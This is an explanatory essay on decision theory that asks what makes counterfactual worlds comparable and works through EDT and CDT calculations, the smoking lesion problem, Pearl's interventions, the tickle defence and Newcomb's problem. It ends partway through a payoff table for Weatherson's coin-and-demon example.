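# Comparability of Counterfactuals in Decision Theory

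## What it means to compare counterfactuals

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options. In most versions, the agent imagines what would happen under each option, values the results, and chooses the option with the best one. Claims about what would happen if something were so are called counterfactuals, and so are the possible worlds (complete ways things could be) that they describe. Comparability concerns whether it is fair to judge options by comparing those worlds. *What makes counterfactuals comparable?*, a post by Chris Leong on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates the worry with a drug trial. Researchers give aspirin to a group of healthy people and withhold it from a second group, most of whom have cancer. The first group feels less pain, but its members were healthier to begin with, so the difference is not evidence about aspirin's effect.

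An agent who follows a decision theory may make the same mistake as the researchers. The theory supplies a world for each option, and the agent calculates how good each world is. If one of those worlds contains an advantage that the option did not help produce, the agent wrongly credits the option with it. Leong asks whether the worlds a theory supplies are similar enough to compare fairly. The leading case is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already either put a million dollars in a closed box or left it empty, depending on what it expected you to choose.

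Leong also had a tactical reason for asking whether counterfactuals are comparable. Attempts to say what counterfactuals are had led to logical counterfactuals (suppositions that some truth of logic or mathematics is otherwise, for instance that a fixed program gives a different output) and stalled there. Comparability looked like an easier question, and one that people needed to answer before they could know what they were looking for. This may be optimistic, because an agent takes only one option and the worlds in which it takes the others are hypothetical, so it is hard to check whether they match before knowing how to construct them. Medical researchers, by contrast, compare groups of real patients and can repair a bad trial by assigning patients at random.

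### Three questions under one word

Comparing counterfactuals is difficult partly because "comparable" can cover three different questions. One is which world represents an option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes a classic puzzle about this, which the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in 1947. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of a match that nobody ever strikes, but only if the imagined world keeps the oxygen in the room, the dryness of the match and the laws of physics. That world cannot keep every other actual fact, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman proposed keeping the facts that are "cotenable" with striking the match. The obvious definition of "cotenable" facts, as those that would still hold if I struck the match, is circular because it relies on another counterfactual.

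Another question, raised by the aspirin trial, is whether the worlds agree in everything the choice does not control. Goodman's puzzle is not a problem for the trial, since it is clear who is in which group. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Ian Wells sets a parallel condition for comparisons between people. How well two people do is a guide to how well they chose only if they had an equal opportunity to succeed.

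Finally, one can ask whether the outcomes can be ranked by value. Suppose two worlds are fully specified and identical up to the moment of choice, and one choice leads to the life of an ascetic monk and the other to the life of a happy libertine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, in discussing what utilities measure, that there may be no good answer to which life contains more good. If there is none, matching the two worlds more carefully would not provide one.

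### Two formulas for the value of an option

An option is one of the actions open to the agent at the moment of choice. Wolfgang Schwarz adds that no option should include a fact that is outside the agent's control and that the agent is not certain of. Suppose that on a quiz show, raising your hand amounts to betting that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. If you describe the option as "raising my hand, Caesar having crossed the Rubicon", the bet cannot lose, and raising your hand trivially comes out best. The comparison would be unfair because the description of the option already assumes that you win.

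An outcome is what results from an option, described in enough detail to settle everything the agent cares about. Its utility is a number that measures how good it is, or how strongly the agent prefers it. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The conditional probability P(X | Y) is the probability of X given Y, which equals P(X and Y) divided by P(Y) if P(Y) is not zero.

David Lewis's *Causal decision theory* (1981) defines a dependency hypothesis, K for short, as a full specification of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. You may not know which K is true, and you can't influence which one is. In Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), a decision situation consists of a set of options, a set of dependency hypotheses, a set of outcomes, and the agent's credences and utilities. In the simple cases, an option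 A together with a hypothesis K yields exactly one outcome, whose utility is u(AK).

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an option is as good as the outcome you should expect on learning that you take it. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an option is as good as what it can be expected to bring about, with everything it does not influence held fixed. With the sums running over all the dependency hypotheses, the two values are:

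EDT: V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(AK)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(AK)

CDT and EDT differ only in the weights they give to the circumstances you might be in. CDT uses the same weights for every option, based on how likely you now think each circumstance is. EDT's weights can change from one option to the next, because taking an option may be evidence about which circumstances you are in.

Often it is no such evidence, and then the theories agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on expected utility has a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella, with these utilities:

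| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It does not rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The columns can serve as dependency hypotheses because the walker has no influence on the rain and each column fixes what would follow from either option. For CDT, U(take) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and U(leave) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. EDT uses the probability of rain given each option. If picking up an umbrella gives the walker no new evidence about the weather, that probability is 0.6 for both options, so V(take) = 5 and V(leave) = 4. The walker should take the umbrella on either theory.

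Now suppose the walker tends to take the umbrella after half-noticing signs of rain, so that the probability of rain is 0.9 given taking it and 0.3 given leaving it. If the walker is equally likely to do either, the overall probability of rain is still 0.6, and the CDT values are still 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it. But V(leave) is now 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, while V(take) is still 5. EDT therefore favours leaving the umbrella, because leaving it is evidence of dry weather. A causal decision theorist will object that this compares leaving the umbrella on a day that is probably dry with taking it on a day that is probably wet, even though the walker's choice has no effect on the weather.

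The opposite mistake is to hold too much fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass an exam or fail it, so he should not study. Holding the exam result fixed makes his two options look comparable, but studying affects the result.

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns utilities to a version of the case. Passing is worth 1 with studying and 5 without, and failing is worth −8 with studying and −2 without. Not studying is therefore better whether the student passes or fails. Yet if the probability of passing is 0.9 with studying and 0.2 without, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6. EDT and CDT both favor studying, provided that studying causes the difference in probability. According to Schwarz, each side of the larger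 debate accuses the other of a mistake like the student's. Both require the states, here passing and failing, to be independent of the options, but EDT requires probabilistic independence and CDT causal independence.

There are two ways of supposing something, such as that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If you add this to your beliefs and adjust them as little as possible, you still believe that Hitler never used such weapons, and you infer that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented it. If you instead ask what would have happened, you keep history as it was up to that point and work out what follows, and you conclude that Hitler would probably have used them. EDT evaluates options by supposing them in the first way, while one standard version of CDT uses the second. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow argues that all the founders of CDT relied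 on counterfactuals, though they disagreed about how to interpret them. So only CDT compares counterfactuals in the narrow sense, but Leong's question applies to both theories because both compare imagined worlds.

The umbrella example also shows that when the agent is uncertain, the formulas need utilities that measure how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. If we change the utilities from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the recommendation changes to leaving it.

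### Four ways to resist the demand

Leong lists four ways to resist the demand that counterfactuals be comparable. The most radical is to deny that there are any counterfactuals to compare. Leong's *Reference Post* on "trivial" decision problems gives the reasoning behind this view. If a problem specifies the agent and the world completely, only one option is consistent with the specification, and the natural answer to "what should the agent do?" is "the only thing it can". Leong replies that the question can also be read as being about a set of worlds, one for each option, which must be added to the problem before there is anything to decide. Another exam example shows why this is needed. A student reasons that the result was determined at the start of time, and goes to the beach. Leong thinks the student mixes the two readings, taking the fixed outcome from one and the choice between studying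 and the beach from the other. EDT also needs something added, because in a completely specified problem the options the agent does not take have probability zero, which leaves the conditional probabilities in EDT's formula undefined.

A milder response accepts counterfactuals but rejects the demand that every world compared have the same past. That demand seems to assume that present actions cannot affect the past, and Leong notes that this assumption would lack support if there were no fundamental difference between forward and backward causation. Or perhaps only the agent's information before the choice has to match, not the facts themselves. Leong thinks one could justify EDT on these terms. The aspirin trial suggests a difficulty, which one commenter on the post raises. The trial seems fair to researchers who have not heard about the cancer, but it is still useless. A defender of EDT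 can correctly answer that an agent has only its information to go on. But in the altered umbrella case, the walker's information includes the fact that the choice does not influence the weather, and EDT's formula does not use that fact.

CDT arguably meets the demand for comparability easily, because it leaves the past alone and intervenes only at the moment of decision. If comparability depends only on the past, and worlds with identical pasts are comparable, then the worlds CDT supplies are always comparable. Leong sees that this could become an argument for CDT, since a rule that allowed only exactly matching pasts would exclude almost every rival. But the argument depends on its first premise, and an evidential decision theorist has no reason to grant that matching pasts are what make a comparison fair. The argument also assumes that a different choice can follow from exactly the same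 past, which is hard to maintain if the past and the laws of nature together determine what you do.

The last objection is that there are many notions of comparability, and that asking for "the" notion is meaningless until someone says what it is for. Ordinary counterfactuals lend this some support, because which facts the imagined world keeps depends on the context. In a conversation about Caesar's brutality, it sounds right to say that if he had been in charge in the Korean War, he would have used the atom bomb. In a conversation about his choice of weapons, it may sound better to say that he would have used catapults. But naming the purpose does not settle the dispute in decision theory, since evidential and causal decision theorists are both trying to say how an agent should choose and still disagree about what to hold fixed.

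### A box worth 5 and a box worth 10

Leong closes with some test questions. In the first, you may take one of two boxes. One contains something worth 5 units of utility, and the other something worth 10. Almost nobody would dispute that the world in which you get 5 and the world in which you get 10 are comparable, but Leong asks why they are.

In the two-box example, it is clear which world goes with each option, the boxes' contents are the same in both worlds, and 5 and 10 lie on one scale. Every kind of comparability is present, so we cannot tell from the example which of them a fair comparison depends on. One commenter, Vojta, defines comparability differently. He calls two scenarios comparable, relative to a model of the world and a series of observations, if both are possible in the model and consistent with the observations. You have seen two boxes and your model leaves open which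 one you will take, so the two scenarios are comparable by this definition. In reply, Leong treats cases of real uncertainty like this one as the starting point for a definition, much as people started with the counting numbers and later extended the idea of number to fractions, zero and negatives. On that view, we have to decide how far to extend the concept to harder cases, guided by what is natural.

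Vojta points out a complication even in the easy case. Suppose the model also includes the fact that you always maximise utility. Then taking the 5 is no longer possible in the model, so the two worlds stop being comparable under the proposed definition, although nothing about the boxes has changed. Vojta answers that most people, when asked to imagine taking the 5, implicitly relax the assumption that they are maximisers.

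## Smoking and a shared genetic cause

In the smoking lesion problem, an agent who enjoys smoking must decide whether to smoke. Smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers, but the agent is sure that smoking is harmless. The difference arises because a certain gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. (Some versions have a brain lesion in place of the gene, hence the name.)

Smoking does cause lung cancer, but people once took the genetic explanation seriously. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (Stern 2016) notes that the statistician R. A. Fisher entertained it in 1959 without endorsing it. Tobacco companies promoted it, assuming that people who believed it would keep smoking. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that, according to EDT, these people should apparently have quit anyway, since smoking is bad news whether it causes cancer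 or only indicates it.

Suppose that 20% of people carry the gene, and that 80% of carriers and 20% of everyone else smoke. Cancer strikes 90% of carriers and 5% of others, whether they smoke or not. In a population of 1,000, the numbers are:

| | Smokers | Cancers among smokers | Non-smokers | Cancers among non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers (200) | 160 | 144 | 40 | 36 |
| Others (800) | 160 | 8 | 640 | 32 |
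| Everyone | 320 | 152 (47.5%) | 680 | 68 (10%) |

Half of the smokers carry the gene, but only about 6% of the non-smokers do.

Let smoking be worth +10 and cancer −100, and suppose the agent knows nothing relevant beyond these figures. EDT uses the cancer rate among people who make the same choice, so V(smoke) = 10 − 47.5 = −37.5 and V(abstain) = −10. CDT uses the agent's current 20% credence that they have the gene, which makes the probability of cancer 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22% for either option. So U(smoke) = 10 − 22 = −12 and U(abstain) = −22. The agent should therefore abstain according to EDT and smoke according to CDT.

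Most philosophers agree with CDT here. Schwarz reports in *Realistic Newcomb Problems* (EDC, ch. 4) that almost everyone thinks abstaining is the wrong advice, though Stern finds that intuitions conflict.

### What makes two groups comparable

Epidemiologists use the term confounding for the problem with comparing the 47.5% and 10% cancer rates. On one standard definition, the non-smokers are comparable with the smokers if they get cancer at the rate the smokers would have had without smoking. Smoking has no effect on cancer here, so the smokers' rate would still have been 47.5%. The non-smokers' rate is 10%, so the whole gap is due to confounding. This definition relies on a counterfactual about the smokers, and *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) explicitly bases its treatment of confounding on a counterfactual model of causation.

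A closely related term is exchangeability, which means that swapping two groups' treatments would leave the results the same. Here, that would mean the non-smokers would have fared just as the smokers did if they had smoked, and vice versa. Our two groups are not exchangeable, because if they swapped habits, the new smokers would have the 10% rate.

Randomisation makes groups exchangeable, apart from chance imbalances. If a coin flip decides who smokes, each group will contain about 20% carriers, and about 22% of each will get cancer. The statistical condition behind this is exogeneity, which *Potential Outcome Rankings for Counterfactual Decision Making* (Kawakami and Tian, 2026) states in terms of potential outcomes, the results a person would have under each option. Exogeneity holds if these outcomes are probabilistically independent of the option the person actually takes. The average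 result among people who take an option then equals the average result if everyone took it.

Researchers who cannot run a trial can adjust for the gene instead. They find the cancer rate among smokers separately for carriers and for others, and then weight the two rates by the shares of carriers and others in the whole population:

P(cancer | smokes, gene) × P(gene) + P(cancer | smokes, no gene) × P(no gene) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.22

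The same calculation for non-smokers also gives 0.22. The unadjusted rate of 47.5% comes from weighting by P(gene | smokes), which is 0.5, instead of P(gene). EDT's formula differs from CDT's in the same way, with the gene as the dependency hypothesis. But adjustment works only if smokers and non-smokers are exchangeable among carriers and among non-carriers, which an unmeasured second gene could prevent.

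Confounding can also hide a real harm. Stern describes a case in which smoking does raise the risk of cancer, but a gene that makes people smoke also protects them from it, and the two effects cancel out. For example, with the same shares of carriers and smokers as before, the cancer rates could be 5% for carriers who abstain, 20% for carriers who smoke, 39% for others who abstain and 54% for others who smoke. Smoking then adds 15 percentage points to the risk in both groups, yet 37% of both smokers and non-smokers get cancer. With the same utilities as before, EDT now favours smoking, at −27 against −37, and CDT favours abstaining, at −32.2 against −37.2. This version seems to deserve more attention than the original, because an agent who follows EDT here does something it knows to be dangerous.

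### Cutting the arrows into the act

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, developed a notation for the difference between seeing that something is so and making it so. His *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (1993) illustrates the difference with wet ground during a drought. If you find the ground wet, you learn something about the cause, perhaps that it rained, but if you watered the ground yourself, its wetness tells you nothing about the weather.

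The notation is used with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. For the smoking lesion, one arrow runs from the gene to smoking and another from the gene to cancer, with none between smoking and cancer. To find the effect of do(smoke), you delete every arrow into smoking, set smoking to "yes" and leave the rest of the graph unchanged. The probability of having the gene stays at 20%, so P(cancer | do(smoke)) is 22%, whereas P(cancer | smoke) is 47.5%. Pearl and others call an action represented this way an intervention, and it can change only what lies downstream of it in the graph. The coin flip in the randomised trial is such an intervention.

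In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Meek and Glymour used this idea to reinterpret the dispute between EDT and CDT. They argued that both sides can use the same formula with conditional probabilities, and that they differ over whether to condition on the act itself or on an intervention that brings it about. You should put 22% into the formula and smoke if you regard your choice as an intervention, but put in 47.5% and abstain if you regard it as another product of your genes. Stern also endorses Christopher Hitchcock's related proposal that anyone discussing a decision problem should use a causal model to make explicit the assumed causal structure and the question at issue.

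This solution is attractive but faces several difficulties. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that suitable interventions may not exist. If earlier causes fully determine what an agent does, as they do for a robot, the act has no independent cause, yet the agent still has a decision to make. Where an independent cause does exist, it may also be outside the agent's control, such as a random electrical fluctuation in the muscles.

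Another difficulty is that when an agent is uncertain about the probabilities, even a choice cut off from all its usual causes can be evidence about things it does not affect. Schwarz, developing a point of Stern's, imagines an agent who is sure that intervening does not affect some outcome, but divides its credence equally between two hypotheses. The intervention and the outcome each have a chance of 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.1 on the second. The agent's credence in the outcome is 0.5, but conditional on the intervention it rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because the intervention is evidence for the first hypothesis.

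Stern's interventionist decision theory avoids this by evaluating do(A) separately within each causal hypothesis K and then averaging, using the agent's credences in the hypotheses before the choice:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(do(A), K)

Schwarz replies that this makes the interventions redundant. If we count "you have the gene" and "you lack the gene" as separate hypotheses, the average is 22% for both options even if we cut no arrows. The result is Lewis's theory, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses.

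In later work, Stern tries to rescue Meek and Glymour's version by adding conditions on what counts as a genuine choice. One condition, in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, is that you must be certain of your chance of choosing each option. Schwarz's two hypotheses would then have to give the same chance of intervening, so intervening could not be evidence for one over the other.

This does not help with foreknowledge, as Stern's birthweight problem shows. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if their mothers smoked, because smoking explains the low weight, which makes a dangerous genetic condition less likely. Even as an intervention, smoking would therefore be evidence that the baby lacks the condition, though it would not change the baby's genes. To handle such cases, Stern considers a stronger condition, that every option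 in a genuine choice must have the same chance, but grants that it may be too strict, since most people come to a decision already disposed one way or the other.

Gallow's review of *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, raises what seems the most damaging objection to Meek and Glymour's diagnosis. Whether your choice is an intervention matters to an evidential decision theorist, but a causal decision theorist will tell you to smoke either way. So the two sides cannot simply be disagreeing about whether choices are interventions.

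### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT can reply without appealing to interventions. The figures of 47.5% and 10% are right if you know only the population statistics. But if the gene makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, you can notice the urge, or "tickle", before you decide. The urge is already evidence that you have the gene, and acting on it gives you no further evidence.

Suppose that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers feel the urge. Whether or not they have the gene, 87.5% of people who feel the urge smoke, and 12.5% of people who don't feel it smoke. These figures reproduce the original smoking rates of 80% for carriers and 20% for non-carriers. If you feel the urge, your probability of cancer is about 64% whether or not you smoke, so V(smoke) is about −54 and V(abstain) is about −64. If you don't feel the urge, the probability is about 7%, so V(smoke) is about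 3 and V(abstain) is about −7. In both cases EDT favours smoking by 10 points, as CDT does.

Vassend (2022) observes in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* that the defence in effect conditions on a confounder. The urge lies on the path from the gene to smoking, so holding it fixed removes the correlation between smoking and cancer. You then compare smokers with non-smokers only among people who share your urge or your lack of one. The gene must influence smoking only through something you know about, but the urge need not reveal for certain who has the gene.

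The defence fails if the gene also affects smoking other than through the urge. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which the gene affects whether people who intend to smoke go through with it. Suppose that 88% of carriers with the urge end up smoking, but only 50% of non-carriers with the urge do. Among people with the urge, about 73% of smokers and 35% of non-smokers then get cancer, so EDT again favours abstaining. Ahmed replies, in the book that Schwarz discusses, that the agent's real option in such a case is to try to smoke, and that trying is not evidence of the gene. Schwarz accepts this reply, which fits the rule that an option should not include anything outside the agent's control.

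The assumption that you know your own desires is harder to defend. Schwarz points out that decision theory requires agents to choose what is best by their actual beliefs and desires, and an agent might do this reliably without knowing what they are. Ahmed suggests that deliberation would reveal your desire, because you become confident that you will smoke as you decide to do it. Schwarz answers that smoking would still be bad news while you are undecided. Once you are certain that you will smoke, abstaining has probability zero and EDT leaves its value undefined.

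In Schwarz's example, the gene causes a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, so every carrier smokes. You lack the gene, slightly prefer smoking to abstaining, and strongly prefer to avoid cancer, but you do not know this about yourself. Abstaining would show that you lack the gene, so EDT favours abstaining, while CDT favours smoking. If you knew your own preferences, you could infer at once that you were not a carrier, and the defence would work. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the example is coherent, but thinks that any coherent case in which EDT gives bad advice would be a problem for EDT, even if the case were unrealistic.

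### Group averages and individuals

So far, a fair comparison has meant a comparison of averages in matched groups. Even a perfect match leaves open which option is best for a particular person. Kawakami and Tian illustrate this with eight students who could each take class A, B or C. The table lists the score every student would get in every class, so the same eight students appear in each column:

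| Student | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 4 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| 5 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 6 | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| 7 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| 8 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 49.375 | 43.75 |

Class A has the highest average, but only because of student 8, the one student for whom it is best. Class B is best for four of the eight. The most common complete ranking, which three students share, puts C first and A last. Kawakami and Tian therefore propose two alternatives to comparing averages. One is to choose the option most likely to be the best for an individual. The other is to find the most probable ranking of all the options and choose the top option.

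These probabilities are much harder to estimate than averages. A randomised trial shows how scores are distributed in each class, but it does not show which scores belong to the same student, because nobody takes all three classes. Kawakami and Tian therefore assume rank invariance, which means that each person would have the same percentile rank under every option. Their example violates this assumption, since student 8 would come first in class A and last in the other two. Without the assumption, they can derive only upper and lower bounds on the probabilities.

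They also apply the method to data on 35 heart surgery patients, each of whom received one of three blood-circulation systems. System B had the best average result on a measure of blood clotting, but they estimate that it was the best choice for only 49% of patients. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 82%.

Kawakami and Tian do not claim that either rule is better in general. But if the scores are utilities, EDT and CDT both require choosing by the average, and the probability of being best does not reflect how large the differences between scores are. Choosing B over A raises the scores of students 1 to 7 by between 10 and 20 points each and lowers student 8's score by 95.

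The two approaches agree in the smoking lesion problem because smoking makes every individual better off by 10. Equal cancer rates among smokers and non-smokers in a trial would not establish this. If smoking gave cancer to 5% of people and prevented it in another 5%, both groups would still have a rate of 22%. So we have to stipulate that smoking makes no difference to whether anyone gets cancer.

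### Does the same objection apply to one-boxers?

The usual objection to EDT is that it compares people predisposed to cancer with people who are not. Leong's third test question in *What makes counterfactuals comparable?* is whether, if this objection is sound, we must also reject the comparison that favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers take only the closed box and usually find a million dollars in it, while two-boxers also take a visible thousand and usually find the closed box empty. The two groups differ in what was in the box before they chose, much as smokers and non-smokers differ in their genes.

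Leong's *Counterfactuals: Smoking Lesion vs. Newcomb's* shows how similar the two problems are. The lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and the state of your brain causes both your decision and the prediction. Yet many people readily imagine a non-smoker smoking without the lesion, but resist imagining a one-boxer taking both boxes without a change in the prediction. Leong suggests that this is because the brain and the decision are more tightly linked. We can imagine the lesion's hormones failing to reach the brain, but it is hard to imagine a brain settling on one choice while its owner makes another. Convention also plays a part. If the lesion no longer affected behaviour, it would still cause cancer, and we are willing to call that the same problem.

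This may explain why people's intuitions about the two cases differ, but it is less clear that it justifies choosing differently in them. A causal decision theorist can grant that one link is tighter and still point out that the choice affects neither the lesion nor the prediction. Epidemiologists would reject the smoking comparison because the groups already differed in something the choice does not influence. Anyone who rejects it for that reason seems committed to rejecting the one-boxer's comparison as well.

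There are other reasons for rejecting it. Someone who relies on the tickle defence objects only that the agent already has the evidence that smoking would provide. The same objection applies to Newcomb's problem if the agent can detect in themselves whatever the predictor detected. According to Gallow's review, José Luis Bermúdez thinks that agents can do this in realistic cases. If they can't, an evidential decision theorist may consistently smoke and take one box.

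Functional decision theory (FDT) offers another way to separate the cases. It says you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever something runs or predicts that procedure. The Alignment Forum's entry *Smoking Lesion* notes that FDT favours smoking. You should hold the gene fixed because it does not predict your reasoning. The predictor does, so you should treat the contents of the box as varying with your choice. This answer works only if a defender of FDT can explain why yesterday's prediction belongs with the things you are deciding, even though your choice cannot cause it to have been different.

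## Newcomb's problem: whose winnings may be compared

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, offers a player an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the closed box (one-boxing, or O) or both boxes (two-boxing, or T). A predictor has already examined the player, put the million in the closed box if it expected one-boxing, and otherwise left the box empty. Suppose the predictor predicts correctly for 90% of the people who take one box and 90% of those who take both. The player knows this and cares only about the money.

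| | The million is there | The closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two-box | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The columns are dependency hypotheses, since nothing the player does now can change what is in the box. EDT weights them by their probability given each option:

V(O) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(T) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

CDT uses the same weights for both options. If p is the player's credence that the million is there, then:

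U(O) = p × 1,000,000

U(T) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

So two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever p is. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* states the principle behind this argument, which is that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off.

The predictor need only be slightly better than chance. If it is right with probability R about both one-boxers and two-boxers, EDT favours one-boxing when 1,000,000 × R is greater than 1,000,000 × (1 − R) + 1,000, which means any R above 0.5005. But the predictor must be this accurate about each group, not just overall. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) discusses an argument by Isaac Levi that depends on this point. If 90% of players take both boxes, a predictor that always predicts two-boxing is right 90% of the time,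 but the closed box is always empty, so one-boxing provides no evidence about its contents.

Neal adds that, given the players' choice, nothing they know about themselves should change the probability that the prediction is correct. This excludes the tickle defence.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Wells imagines two players, Eva and Casey, who face the problem every month for years and forget each round before the next. Eva one-boxes and usually leaves with a million, while Casey two-boxes and usually leaves with a thousand.

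The quickest version of the argument is that a rational choice maximises expected return, and one-boxing has the higher expected return. Wells objects that "expected return" here means EDT's V, so the first premise assumes what a causal decision theorist denies. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. People who follow EDT in Newcomb's problem end up richer, on average, than people who follow CDT, and one-boxers think the best explanation is that following EDT is rational and following CDT is not. This version relies only on the ordinary thought that people who choose well tend to do well.

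Casey can't put the difference down to bad luck. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Chloe points out that she could have won $1,001,000. Erica answers that as the number of rounds grows, it becomes almost certain that her own average winnings will be close to $900,000 and Chloe's close to $101,000. Two-boxers can therefore predict that they will do worse, as Ahmed and Price (2011) emphasise in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*.

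### The opportunity defence

The standard reply is that one-boxers had more money in front of them than two-boxers did. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave this reply in 1978, and concluded that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich by rewarding the irrationality it predicts. David Lewis and James Joyce later endorsed the reply. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis writes that when two-boxers chose, "there were no millions to be had". He prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money arrives before the choice and the choice doesn't cause it.

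Schwarz's blog post *Why ain'cha rich?*, which shares its title with Lewis's paper, considers what each player could have won. A one-boxer who won $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while a two-boxer who won $1,000 would have had nothing by taking only one. Schwarz compares the one-boxers' argument to advising people to fly first class because first-class passengers are rich.

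*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes Joyce's version of the problem, which has no boxes. A psychologist stops you on the way to the bank on Monday and offers you a $1,000 bill. The previous Friday, the psychologist put $1 million in your account if they predicted you would refuse, and nothing otherwise. Gallow's Chloe uses a similar case to answer Erica, who says that one-boxing raised her own fortune by a million while two-boxing raised Chloe's by only a thousand. If the million is already in the bank, refusing the bill adds nothing to anyone's fortune and accepting it adds $1,000. Erica agrees that the two games are alike in every relevant respect and that she would still refuse, so she can't measure success by how much a player's fortune grows at the moment of choice.

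The defence is strongest in a case that Wells calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but yesterday an observer looked at the player and put the million in the closed box if the player seemed to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, one-boxes every month and usually makes a million. Green, who has green eyes, two-boxes and usually makes a thousand. Blue is much richer but gives up $1,000 each time, while Green could not have done better. If a theory recommended one-boxing in Bluecomb and most of its followers had blue eyes, they would be rich too, but because of their eyes rather than the quality of the theory's advice.

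Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans brains for a neural property, E, which one-boxers usually have and two-boxers usually lack. Eva is rich because she has E and the predictor gives money to people with E, just as the observer gives money to people with blue eyes. Wells accepts that winnings can still reveal who chose well when, for example, a fair coin decides what goes in the box.

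Bluecomb shows that a difference in wealth doesn't establish a difference in rationality, but it is less decisive about Newcomb's problem. Wells notes that EDT recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb, because players already know their own eye colour and one-boxing would give them no new evidence about it. Eva, however, doesn't know whether she has E until her choice gives her evidence of it. An evidential decision theorist can therefore accept everything Wells says about Blue and Green but deny that Eva is like Blue.

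### When do two players face the same choice?

Erica holds that we may compare two people's winnings if they face the same choice, that is, if they have "the same options, evidence, probabilities, and desires". By this rule, we may compare Eva's winnings with Casey's, because they have the same evidence, but not Blue's with Green's, because their evidence differs. Gallow credits this view to Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

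Schwarz thinks that two people face the same choice only if all the relevant facts outside their control are the same, including the contents of the closed box. If we group players this way, two-boxers win exactly $1,000 more than one-boxers in every group. Ahmed complains in the book that nobody can justify singling out those groups without begging the question. Schwarz agrees, but says that Ahmed can't justify his own grouping either.

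To show that unequal options spoil a comparison, Schwarz imagines a dinner at which people who have defended CDT choose from a five-star menu and people who have defended EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Nobody would take the better meals as evidence for CDT. The example doesn't favour Schwarz's rule over Ahmed's, because both rules forbid comparing diners who have different options and know it.

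A betting case by Frank Arntzenius is a harder test. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. EDT favours the Red Sox whichever you hear, since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. CDT favours the Yankees either way. Over many games, followers of EDT lose an average of 70 cents per bet, and followers of CDT gain 70 cents.

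Ahmed answers that we should compare only people who have heard the same announcement. Red Sox bettors make more than the others among those told they will win, and lose less among those told they will lose. This is consistent with his treatment of Newcomb's problem. Schwarz objects that judging people by their expected winnings, given their evidence at the time and conditional on their choice, is the same as judging them by EDT, whereas the original argument had seemed to offer independent support for the theory.

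Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that evidential decision theorists can't coherently use the argument at all, because in some games they are the poorer ones. In his example, a player sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has already predicted the player's strategy, hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. The player's payoffs are:

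| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
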